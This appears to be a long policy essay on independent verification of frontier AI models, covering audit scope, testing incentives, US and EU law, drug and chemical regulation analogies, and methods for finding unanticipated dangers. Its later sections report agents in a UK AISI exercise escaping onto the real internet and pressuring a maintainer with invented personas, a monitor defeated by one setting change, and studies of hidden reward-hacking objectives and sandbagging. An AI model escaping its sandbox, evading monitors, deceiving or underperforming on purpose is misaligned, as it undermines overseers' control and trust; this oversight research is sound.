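- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model or of user data
- harmful social effects, such as addiction to AI

Auditors would check the company's claims in each category, compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice, and adjust the audit's scope as issues emerge. A developer that left propaganda off its own list would still face questions about it, because propaganda is a form of misuse.

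How much auditors could do with this freedom depends on the assurance level. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, they rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They may be free to adjust the scope but not see enough to know what to add. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, they would see more non-public information and assess the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

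Brundage and colleagues also accept that a single audit may concentrate on particular areas, as long as all the audits together cover everything. Somebody would have to check that they do, because if one auditor takes hacking and another takes alignment, each could reasonably assume that a third is looking at manipulation.

GovAI's researchers recommend that assessments cover at least three areas of a company's internal AI use: its monitoring of agents, the restrictions it places on them, and alignment. Evaluators would get any other information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They could take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. These are strong rights to information, but the three areas leave out biological weapons and propaganda. The researchers treat the three areas as a starting point and want later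 assessments to find more "unknown unknowns".

Good access would at least help a verifier notice which tests are missing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Such a team might well spot an untested danger, but it would still need permission or a budget to test for it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covers only the risk of losing control of a scheming model, starts from the developer's safety claims. Assessors try to verify or disprove each claim, so what gets tested again depends on how the developer words its claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) takes a similar approach, using outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. If the developer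 makes no claim about propaganda, assessors have nothing on that subject to verify or disprove.

Apollo Research has argued that testing only the final version of a model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that outsiders should examine the training run. This would extend the testing to earlier versions of the model, but not to other dangers.

More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day of the Accenture announcement. The signatories want companies to bring in several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas" and let evaluators report where they disagree with each other and with employees. Several evaluators with different specialities are less likely to all miss the same danger, but the signatories don't explain who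 would decide which areas have priority.

They point to a standard called AEF-1 as an example of terms that others could adopt. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard as covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes a requirement for enough technical access to assess "the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator could have that access and still examine the wrong characteristics.

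### Three extra tests

Suppose the invented developer's contract reserves enough budget for the verifier to test three of the twelve areas the developer left out. One of the twelve hides a serious problem, and a test of the right area is certain to find it. If the verifier picks three areas at random, the chance of finding the problem is

3 ÷ 12 = 25%.

In this example, the right to add tests would raise the verifier's chance of finding the problem from zero to only 25%. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting a problem that was there, the verifier's chance would fall to 20%.

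The verifier could instead ask specialists which areas look most dangerous. Say they shortlist four, and there is a 70% chance that the problem is in one of them. Testing three of the four then has a 0.7 × 3/4 = 52.5% chance of finding it, about twice the chance when picking at random.

Specialists can also make the same mistakes as the developer, particularly if they trained in the same field. If their shortlist had only a 10% chance of containing the problem, testing three of its four areas would find the problem 7.5% of the time. To guard against this, the verifier could test two areas from the shortlist and one chosen at random from the remaining ten.

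| How the verifier picks three areas | Good shortlist (70%) | Bad shortlist (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all twelve | 25% | 25% |
| All from the shortlist | 52.5% | 7.5% |
| Two from the shortlist, one at random | 41.5% | 14.5% |

The mixed approach looks sensible for a verifier that is fairly, but not completely, confident in its specialists. It also means the developer can't rule out a test in any area.

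An advantage of choosing areas fully at random is that verifiers can use the results to infer something about the areas nobody tested, just as an auditor can use a representative sample of payments to learn about the rest. With only three tests, they can't infer much. Even if four of the twelve areas had serious problems, three random tests would find none of them about a quarter of the time.

### What the developer does when it can't predict the tests

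Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming, and GovAI's researchers list unannounced assessments as one option. If assessments are unannounced, developers have a harder time preparing a model for a particular test, and they may test more areas themselves.

Suppose the developer cares only about money. It believes each of the twelve areas has a 5% chance of containing a serious problem. Testing one area costs it 0.5 million, and fixing a problem it finds early costs 5 million. If the verifier finds the problem just before release, the delay, repairs and lost customers cost 100 million.

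If the verifier announces its three areas in advance, the developer tests those three and ignores the other nine, where nobody will look. If the verifier keeps its random choice secret, every area has a 25% chance of selection. Testing an area in advance then saves the developer, on average,

0.05 × (0.25 × 100 − 5) = 1 million,

which is twice what the test costs. The developer therefore tests all twelve areas, although the verifier will test only three. In this example the verifier's own tests have a 25% chance of finding a given problem, but the prospect of them leads the developer to find it anyway.

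The incentive can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers. If an early fix costs 30 million, the developer is financially better off not knowing, because a 25% chance of losing 100 million is an expected loss of only 25 million. A right to add three tests might therefore do little about the dangers that are hardest to fix, such as a tendency to deceive that would require retraining the model. This calculation leaves out the other reasons to look that a developer has if it fears the harm itself.

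The 100 million also has to be a real threat. GovAI's researchers suggest that exit clauses could let developers withdraw from an evaluation before anyone publishes the findings. That might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would remove much of their reason to test those areas in advance.

### Cost and delay

Added tests can be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that running several agents through one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not counting pay for the engineers who set it up. That is a small sum for a leading developer, and incidents cost more. GovAI's researchers quote OpenAI's admission that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the Hugging Face attack. Most added tests wouldn't prevent an incident, though.

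The delay that added tests can cause is a better objection. A laboratory study with volunteers can take months, and a developer that had to wait for one might lose its lead to a rival that had made no such agreement. A reserved budget limits the delay because both sides know the number of days in advance. Assessors who work inside the company continuously, as GovAI's researchers recommend, can also reduce delay by starting added tests months before a release.

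The shortage of qualified people is harder to overcome. GovAI's researchers expect that evaluation organisations may have to move staff away from testing models before release. A biologist who spends a month on an added test for one developer can't spend that month checking another developer's ordinary tests.

### Secrecy and dangerous information

To test for a new danger, a verifier may need a version of the model that rarely refuses, or details of the safeguards that block harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, and that leaked safeguard details would help other attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

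Other industries manage similar risks. Testers can work on the company's premises, using its computers. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. GovAI's researchers point out that evaluators under strict enough rules could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

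But some of the precautions would undermine a right to add tests. GovAI's researchers suggest limiting evaluators' access to what their task needs, monitoring their activity against the approved scope, and keeping them physically away from unrelated work. Those rules would make it hard for an evaluator to notice an untested danger outside the scope. To avoid this, the evaluator could choose which danger to test for and watch while the developer's staff run the most sensitive tests. The evaluator would then learn whether the model was dangerous without leaving with instructions for doing harm.

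### Competence

Verifiers may also choose tests badly or design poor ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders' methods vary in quality. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to be sure that results mean much outside the settings of the test.

A poor test can raise a false alarm. In the example with one hidden problem, suppose that a test wrongly reports a problem in 10% of the areas that have none. When the verifier gets an alarm from a randomly chosen area, the chance that it is real is

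(1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 11/12 × 0.1) ≈ 48%.

An alarm from an added test should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatically block a release. But developers' own tests can fail in the same way, so the objection doesn't show that developers should choose what to test for.

Outsiders can also find things that insiders have missed. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. GovAI's researchers report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. The employee relied on Anthropic's access and information to find the flaw, which METR thought would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The best arrangement is probably for the verifier to choose which danger to test for and for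 the developer to help make the test hard enough.

### Arbitrary demands

A verifier might request a test because the danger is fashionable or because its funders worry about it. It might also keep asking for one more test to avoid ever being accused of missing something. Since these assessments are voluntary, the burden would fall on companies that agreed to cooperate. GovAI's researchers similarly worry that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part.

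The contract could require the verifier to justify each added test in writing by naming the harm, describing a plausible route to it, and explaining what result would change a decision. It shouldn't require that a good test already exists, as OpenAI's rule for tracked risks does.

A reserved budget makes much of this unnecessary, because a verifier that wastes five of its 20 days on an eccentric test has only 15 left for the dangers that worry it most.

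### Verifiers who report on their own tests

The most serious objection is that a verifier that adds tests may end up judging its own work as well as the developer's. Accountants' ethics rules treat judging one's own work as a threat to independence, because people rarely look hard for their own mistakes.

Suppose the verifier designs a test for propaganda, the model passes, and the developer adopts the test and cites it in its next safety claim. The same verifier later has to decide whether the evidence, which now includes its own test, supports that claim. If the test was too easy, the verifier would have to admit its error to a client that relied on it.

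The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's work from supplementing it with new tests, but it also expects developers to combine the two. That is fine if a different organisation does each. If one organisation does both, its second sign-off doesn't give readers a second opinion.

A verifier can point out a danger the developer hasn't tested for without creating the same conflict, just as a financial auditor can insist on seeing one more warehouse's invoices without keeping the company's books. The conflict begins when the verifier writes the test, sets the pass mark, and then vouches for the result as part of the developer's claim. To avoid this, the verifier could name the danger and let another group design the test. If it has to design the test itself, it could report the result as its own finding, separately from its opinion on the developer's claim, and somebody else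 could review the test the following year. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. These arrangements all need more qualified people, who are already hard to find.

A right to add tests also exposes the verifier to more blame. Without that right, the verifier can truthfully write that the company chose the areas. If the verifier can add three areas, and people are hurt because of a danger in one of the nine that remain untested, their lawyers will ask why it chose those three.

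It is unclear how a court would answer. English and American courts have been reluctant to make auditors liable to every investor who reads their reports, but they treat physical injury differently. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. An AI verifier that had expressly given no opinion on the nine areas would have a better defence than that inspector, though perhaps not a complete one.

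A plaintiff could use a verifier's own files against it in court. GovAI's researchers cite a case in which a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A verifier's list of dangers it considered but couldn't afford to test would be just as useful to a plaintiff. Verifiers might respond by not writing such lists, by refusing any right to add tests, or by demanding far more tests than they think necessary.

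Brundage and colleagues propose targeted legal protection for good-faith auditing, limited to auditors who follow established best practice and designed to avoid a gap in liability. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. Conditions on legal protection matter because a verifier with complete immunity could test only the three easiest areas and face no liability if the danger turned out to be elsewhere.

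The verifier can do something about this in its report without waiting for legislation. It could write that it tested three of the twelve areas in Appendix B, chose two of them on specialist advice and one at random, and has no evidence about the other nine.

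## Laws that fix the scope of testing and regulators that can order more

A verifier can honestly report that it has no evidence about nine dangers, but nobody is then obliged to test for them. Legislators can change that in three ways. They can list risks that every developer must consider, require an outside audit of whether the developer met its legal duties, or let an official decide that a test is missing and then order it or carry it out.

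An audit can cover no more than the legal duty it checks. If the law requires a developer to follow its own safety policy, the auditor checks the developer's conduct against a document the developer wrote. American states have so far relied on definitions, disclosure and, in one case, an audit. The EU has given its regulator some power to test.

### A definition that works as a list

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois bill passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

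All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only license or build on someone else's model.

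The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define in nearly the same words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
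- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is the closest thing in American law to a mandatory list, but it leaves out a lot. A criminal gang that directs a model through a cyberattack step by step isn't obviously covered, because humans are supervising. A propaganda campaign is covered only if it leads to 50 serious injuries in one incident. If 3 of the invented developer's 12 untested areas met the definition, an auditor would have no legal ground for asking about the other nine, even on the broadest reading of the law.

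The laws also don't say how to test for the risks they do name. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and several other matters. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company decides what score counts as alarming. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires slightly more, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same matters.

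| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Power to order a test | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

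Most of these figures come from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The other two laws omit audits, but earlier versions included them. Steptoe reports this for California, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports it for New York.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

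From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond what the other two states require.

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and DLA Piper (2026) describes that section as the one on frontier AI frameworks. The auditor would therefore check that the developer wrote a framework covering the ten matters on the statutory list, published it, followed it, reviewed it every year, and summarised its risk assessments when it released a model. A developer that promised eight tests in its framework and ran those eight would have complied.

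Two other parts of the section could take an auditor further. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its model poses no catastrophic risk but had never tested whether the model can evade control, an auditor could reasonably call the announcement misleading. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and many developers would claim this exemption. The second requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a respected standard someday listed twenty areas to test, an auditor could ask how the developer had dealt with it. But the law requires only a description, so the developer could comply by saying that it considered the standard and adopted parts of it.

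The section covers models that only staff use, which matters after the Hugging Face attack. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" is a weakness because a developer that made no assessment would seem to have nothing to summarise.

The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read it on site and can restrict note-taking. The Act gives the auditor no right to query a model or run a test. The report must describe any material deviation from the section and recommend ways to improve compliance, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't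 depend on the result.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". These would give an auditor little ground for refusing the job if the framework missed an obvious danger, because the audit criteria are the statute itself, and statutory criteria ordinarily count as suitable.

The Illinois audit is therefore useful against a developer that breaks its promises, but much less useful against one that promises little. The penalties also discourage developers from promising more. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows that California, too, can fine a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A company that skips a manipulation test breaks the law only if its framework covers manipulation, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving manipulation out.

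In New York and Illinois, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company that dropped a risk category, as OpenAI dropped persuasion, would have to explain why in public. This gives companies some reason to keep the categories they have listed, but it doesn't address risks they never listed.

### California's voluntary verifiers

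In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, which cover the people who do the checking. One of them, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so. Their job is much wider than checking a framework, because they could decide that a model needs a propaganda test and say how to run it.

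The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that no developer has to hire a designated verifier, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers.

Early drafts went further and would have made applicants explain how they would deal with named risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that copy themselves out of the company. In one version, certification would have given a developer a complete defence in a lawsuit over harm. In a later one it created a presumption of reasonable care, and in the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. I have some sympathy with weakening this protection, because strong legal protection would have encouraged developers to buy narrow certificates if they could negotiate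 the scope. But the list of named risks was also dropped, and it was worth keeping. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of another draft, shows that "covered audits" once included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". They now concern the internal controls needed to comply with state law.

From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered people from selling or conducting those audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must state the audit's scope and its limitations, including "any matters within the scope of the audit that were not assessed". The phrase "within the scope" weakens this requirement. If the contract covers eight areas and the auditor runs out of time for one, the report must disclose that one but need not mention areas the contract left out.

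AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any assessment they materially designed for the client, so an auditor that added a test might be unable to audit the result. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct the violation.

### Federal proposals

At the federal level, developers have made only voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord. According to Latham & Watkins, a June 2026 executive order set up a government review of new frontier models, which is also voluntary. Illinois has left room for stronger federal rules. It can accept compliance with them in place of its own, provided they include independent audits.

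The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department requested, and they couldn't release a model without complying. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

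The bill's list of harms is also broader than the states' lists. Besides loss of control and weaponisation by an adversary, it includes significant erosion of civil liberties, which might cover mass manipulation. Officials would run the tests, so the developer would no longer make the final decision on scope. Officials could still leave things out because of secrecy, politics or a shortage of staff.

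### The EU AI Act, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess systemic risks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong to this group. Systemic risk is a much wider category than the states' "catastrophic risk", and signatories of the Code of Practice must always consider manipulation. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

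Suppose officials suspect that a model could run a propaganda campaign, and they find no such test in the developer's report.

1. **Questions.** The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue". The Commission can then formally request the developer's documentation, or any further information it needs to assess compliance, and set a deadline (Article 91).
2. **An alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (Article 90). It must give its reasons. It doesn't have to show that the developer broke a rule.
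3. **An evaluation.** After consulting a board of member-state representatives, the AI Office can evaluate the model (Article 92). It can do so to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert.
4. **Experts and access.** The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the work. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
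5. **Measures.** If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
6. **Fines.** A developer that refuses information, access or a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

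The second ground for an evaluation is the more important because it lets the AI Office test a model to investigate its risks, even if the developer has complied with every requirement. By contrast, an Illinois auditor's job ends once it finds that the developer followed its own framework.

The Act does not expressly let the Commission order a developer to run a particular new test. Officials could argue that the developer had neglected its general duty to evaluate, or they could run the test themselves. Running it themselves is quicker and more independent, but requires people with the right skills. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help the AI Office with evaluations, for a total of about €9 million. A large developer could spend that much on a few added tests and the staff to run them. One of the contracts covered harmful manipulation, so the Office has at least planned for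 something like a propaganda test.

A bigger gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, so the Commission probably could not have examined the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. Illinois covers more here than the EU does, through its quarterly summaries of internal use.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. No Article 92 evaluation or fine seems to have become public in the first few months. The Commission may have requested information from developers without this becoming public, because the Act doesn't require it to announce such requests. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

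### Drug studies after approval

American drug regulation has a longer record. A company tests a new drug on perhaps a few thousand people before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^3000), and a single case is easy to dismiss as coincidence.

Until 2007 the FDA could require studies after approval only in special situations and otherwise relied on companies' promises. Congress changed this after Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, had been on sale for five years. The FDA can now require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data indicate the potential for one.

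The third purpose comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering dangers that nobody has tested for. The FDA can rely on scientific data it considers appropriate, including data about chemically related drugs. If one drug damages the liver, the agency can make the manufacturer of a related drug look for liver damage before any patient falls ill. For a drug already on sale, the FDA needs "new safety information", but a new analysis of old data counts.

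The agency also can't demand a study if reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health records would be enough, or a clinical trial if a simpler study would do. When it approved Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine in August 2021, it wrote that spontaneous reports would not be enough to identify an unexpected risk of subclinical myocarditis, a heart inflammation without noticeable symptoms. People don't report a condition they haven't noticed. The agency required Pfizer to run studies that included checking for the condition.

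**Payment, appeal and refusal.** The company pays for the testing, proposes a timetable and reports on progress. It can contest the requirement through the FDA's dispute procedure. A company that refuses can't lawfully keep selling the drug, and it can also be fined. Under the 2007 law, the fine for a continuing violation is up to $250,000 for the first 30 days and then doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in one proceeding. A company that kept refusing would reach the $10 million cap in about eleven months. For a drug that earns billions, the threat to sales matters more than the fines.

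The FDA uses this power routinely, most often at approval, when the company badly wants its consent. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, followed 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had finished only about half and had not started about a fifth. Some delays are not the company's fault, because patients are hard to recruit once they can get the drug from their own doctor.

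In 2013 the FDA told the makers of long-acting opioid painkillers to study misuse, addiction and overdose in long-term users. It later replaced some of the studies with redesigned ones, and in July 2025 it used the results to order changes to the drugs' labels. The process took almost twelve years, and doctors kept prescribing the drugs throughout.

### Chemical tests

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got the power to order chemical tests in 1976, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and for forty years found it very hard to use. The main route required the EPA to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". To learn whether a chemical was dangerous, it first needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, and companies had little reason to produce that evidence voluntarily. (A second route, for chemicals that companies made in large quantities and people were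 widely exposed to, avoided the finding of risk but required other findings.)

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v EPA* (1988), a federal appeals court read the first test less strictly than it might have, holding that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting a risk. Procedure was the greater obstacle. To require a test, the EPA had to write and publish a formal regulation, answer comments and be ready to defend the regulation in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that this could take two to ten years, and that the EPA had required tests for about 200 (0.3%) of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began.

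In 2016 Congress let the EPA order tests directly. The agency also no longer has to find a risk before seeking information to evaluate a chemical it is already reviewing. It must still publish a statement of need explaining what it already knows, why that isn't enough, and why it chose an order. It must normally start with simpler screening tests before demanding expensive ones. Manufacturers pay for the tests, and those that make the same chemical can share one study. Refusing can cost a manufacturer nearly $50,000 a day.

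Orders are faster than regulations but still slow. In 2021 the EPA planned a first round of tests on 24 categories of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" found in some firefighting foams and non-stick coatings. It issued the first order in June 2022 and had issued only four by March 2024.

Companies can challenge a testing order in a federal appeals court, which decides whether substantial evidence supports it. In March 2022 the EPA ordered a study of how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects reproduction in birds, and the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, sued. In July 2024, before the EPA had any data on the birds, the court threw out the order because the agency had relied partly on material outside the public record, and the public record alone did not justify the test.

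An AI regulator should study that case. Much of its evidence about a model would be confidential because it belongs to the developer or could help an attacker. A law that lets the regulator order tests would need a way to show such evidence to a judge. Otherwise, orders based on the most sensitive evidence would be the easiest to overturn.

### Triggers, staff and consequences

| | EU AI Act | FDA | EPA since 2016 |
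|---|---|---|---|
| What allows a test | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Data indicating the potential for a serious risk, if lighter tools won't do | A need for information in a review, or a possible unreasonable risk |
| Who runs it | The AI Office or its experts | The company | The company, usually through a laboratory |
| Who pays | The regulator | The company | The company |
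| Main consequence of refusal | Up to 3% of turnover | Loss of the right to sell | Daily fines |

The old chemicals law set the threshold for ordering tests too high. A regulator that must show a danger exists before ordering a test for it will mostly order tests for dangers that people already know about. The FDA's third purpose is a better example to follow. An AI version might let a regulator require a test when evidence about a model, or about a similar one, indicates the potential for serious harm and existing results don't settle the question. Under such a rule, one company's break-in would be a reason to test its rivals' agents.

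A low threshold for ordering tests also makes it easier for regulators to demand pointless ones. The EPA's statement of need and the FDA's rule about lighter tools are fair safeguards because they give the company a written reason it can challenge, though they also give lawyers more to argue about.

A regulator that orders more testing also has to specify the test. FDA reviewers know a drug well because they have just read its application, and EPA staff can order many studies by citing a published laboratory method. AI has few agreed methods, so an official who orders a developer to "test for manipulation" will get whichever test suits the developer best. The regulator could instead state the question, have the developer propose a method, and then reject or amend it, much as the FDA negotiates study designs and EU supervisors validate the scope of a bank's security test. This takes fewer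 specialists than running the tests, but they must be able to recognise a weak proposal.

Refusal also has to cost more than compliance. Suppose a new test and the delay it causes would cost a developer 40 million. If the largest possible fine is 3 million, as for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, a developer that cares only about money refuses every time. If the developer has a turnover of 20 billion, a fine of 3% would be 600 million, and it complies as soon as it thinks the chance of the full fine is above

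40 ÷ 600 ≈ 6.7%.

The power to stop a release is stronger still, because it doesn't depend on a fine arriving years later.

The biggest problem with applying the older powers to AI is that they are slow. A drug that doctors prescribe for twenty years is still worth studying in year ten, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. If a company fought a testing order in court for two years, the order would by then cover a product nobody used. An AI law would need deadlines in weeks and orders that carry over to the model's successors. It could also require testing to continue while a company appeals. The case for letting officials run tests themselves, as the EU does, is stronger on speed than on cost.

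Even a fast regulator with a low threshold for ordering tests needs some basis for an order, so it cannot write a statement of need for a danger that nobody has imagined. When the FDA looked for unexpected risks, it could reason from related drugs and a known form of heart inflammation.

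## Searching for dangers that no predefined test anticipated

A fixed test consists of a situation for the model and a rule for scoring what the model does in it, and somebody has to think of both in advance. The test will miss a danger if its designers didn't think of the situation that brings it out, or if they didn't anticipate the misbehaviour and so left it out of the scoring rule.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw behaviour that its scoring had not anticipated. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models, an agent went onto the real internet and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer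 to accept it. Nobody could have learned this from the scores for solving the challenge. AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests.

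In December OpenAI described two ways it measures alignment besides fixed tests. It watches what models do during training and real use, and it uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. A verifier can use both methods, and can also bring in human experts to explore the model and investigate incidents.

### Human experts

A team of experts gets access to the model and, ideally, to its training data and internal workings. They question the model, guess what might be wrong, and run a test whose result depends on whether the guess is right. Most guesses turn up no problem. A chemist might notice that the model is oddly good at one step of a process and investigate how far that ability goes, which no fixed test would do.

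Normally nobody can tell how well a search for unanticipated dangers went, because nobody knows how many there were to find. In 2025 Anthropic got around this by training a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

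With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also knew there was something to find, which gave them a good reason to keep going after their first few ideas failed. A verifier with an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop. Experts can also do much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for deliberately underperforming models classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train them.

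Outside evaluators also have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. In two weeks, a team will mostly pursue ideas its members already had, so the choice of members matters a great deal. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants audit teams to match the development team's expertise role for role. That would help outsiders follow what the developer did, but a team that mirrors the developer may also share its blind spots. A team looking for propaganda risks, for example, would benefit from including an election official, even if no developer employs one.

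### AI agents that probe the model

Developers now give much of this exploring to AI agents. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for this purpose, which works roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation.
2. An auditor model plays out the situation in a long conversation with the model under test.
3. A judge model scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

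In tests of 14 models using 111 seed instructions, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and help with misuse. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The conversations are open-ended, but someone still chooses the seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard seeds mostly involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Whoever writes the seeds therefore controls much of the scope, as does whoever writes a list of tests. A verifier that runs the developer's seeds accepts the developer's view of what might go wrong.

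Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how much different tools help. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

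| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a tool that supplies the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
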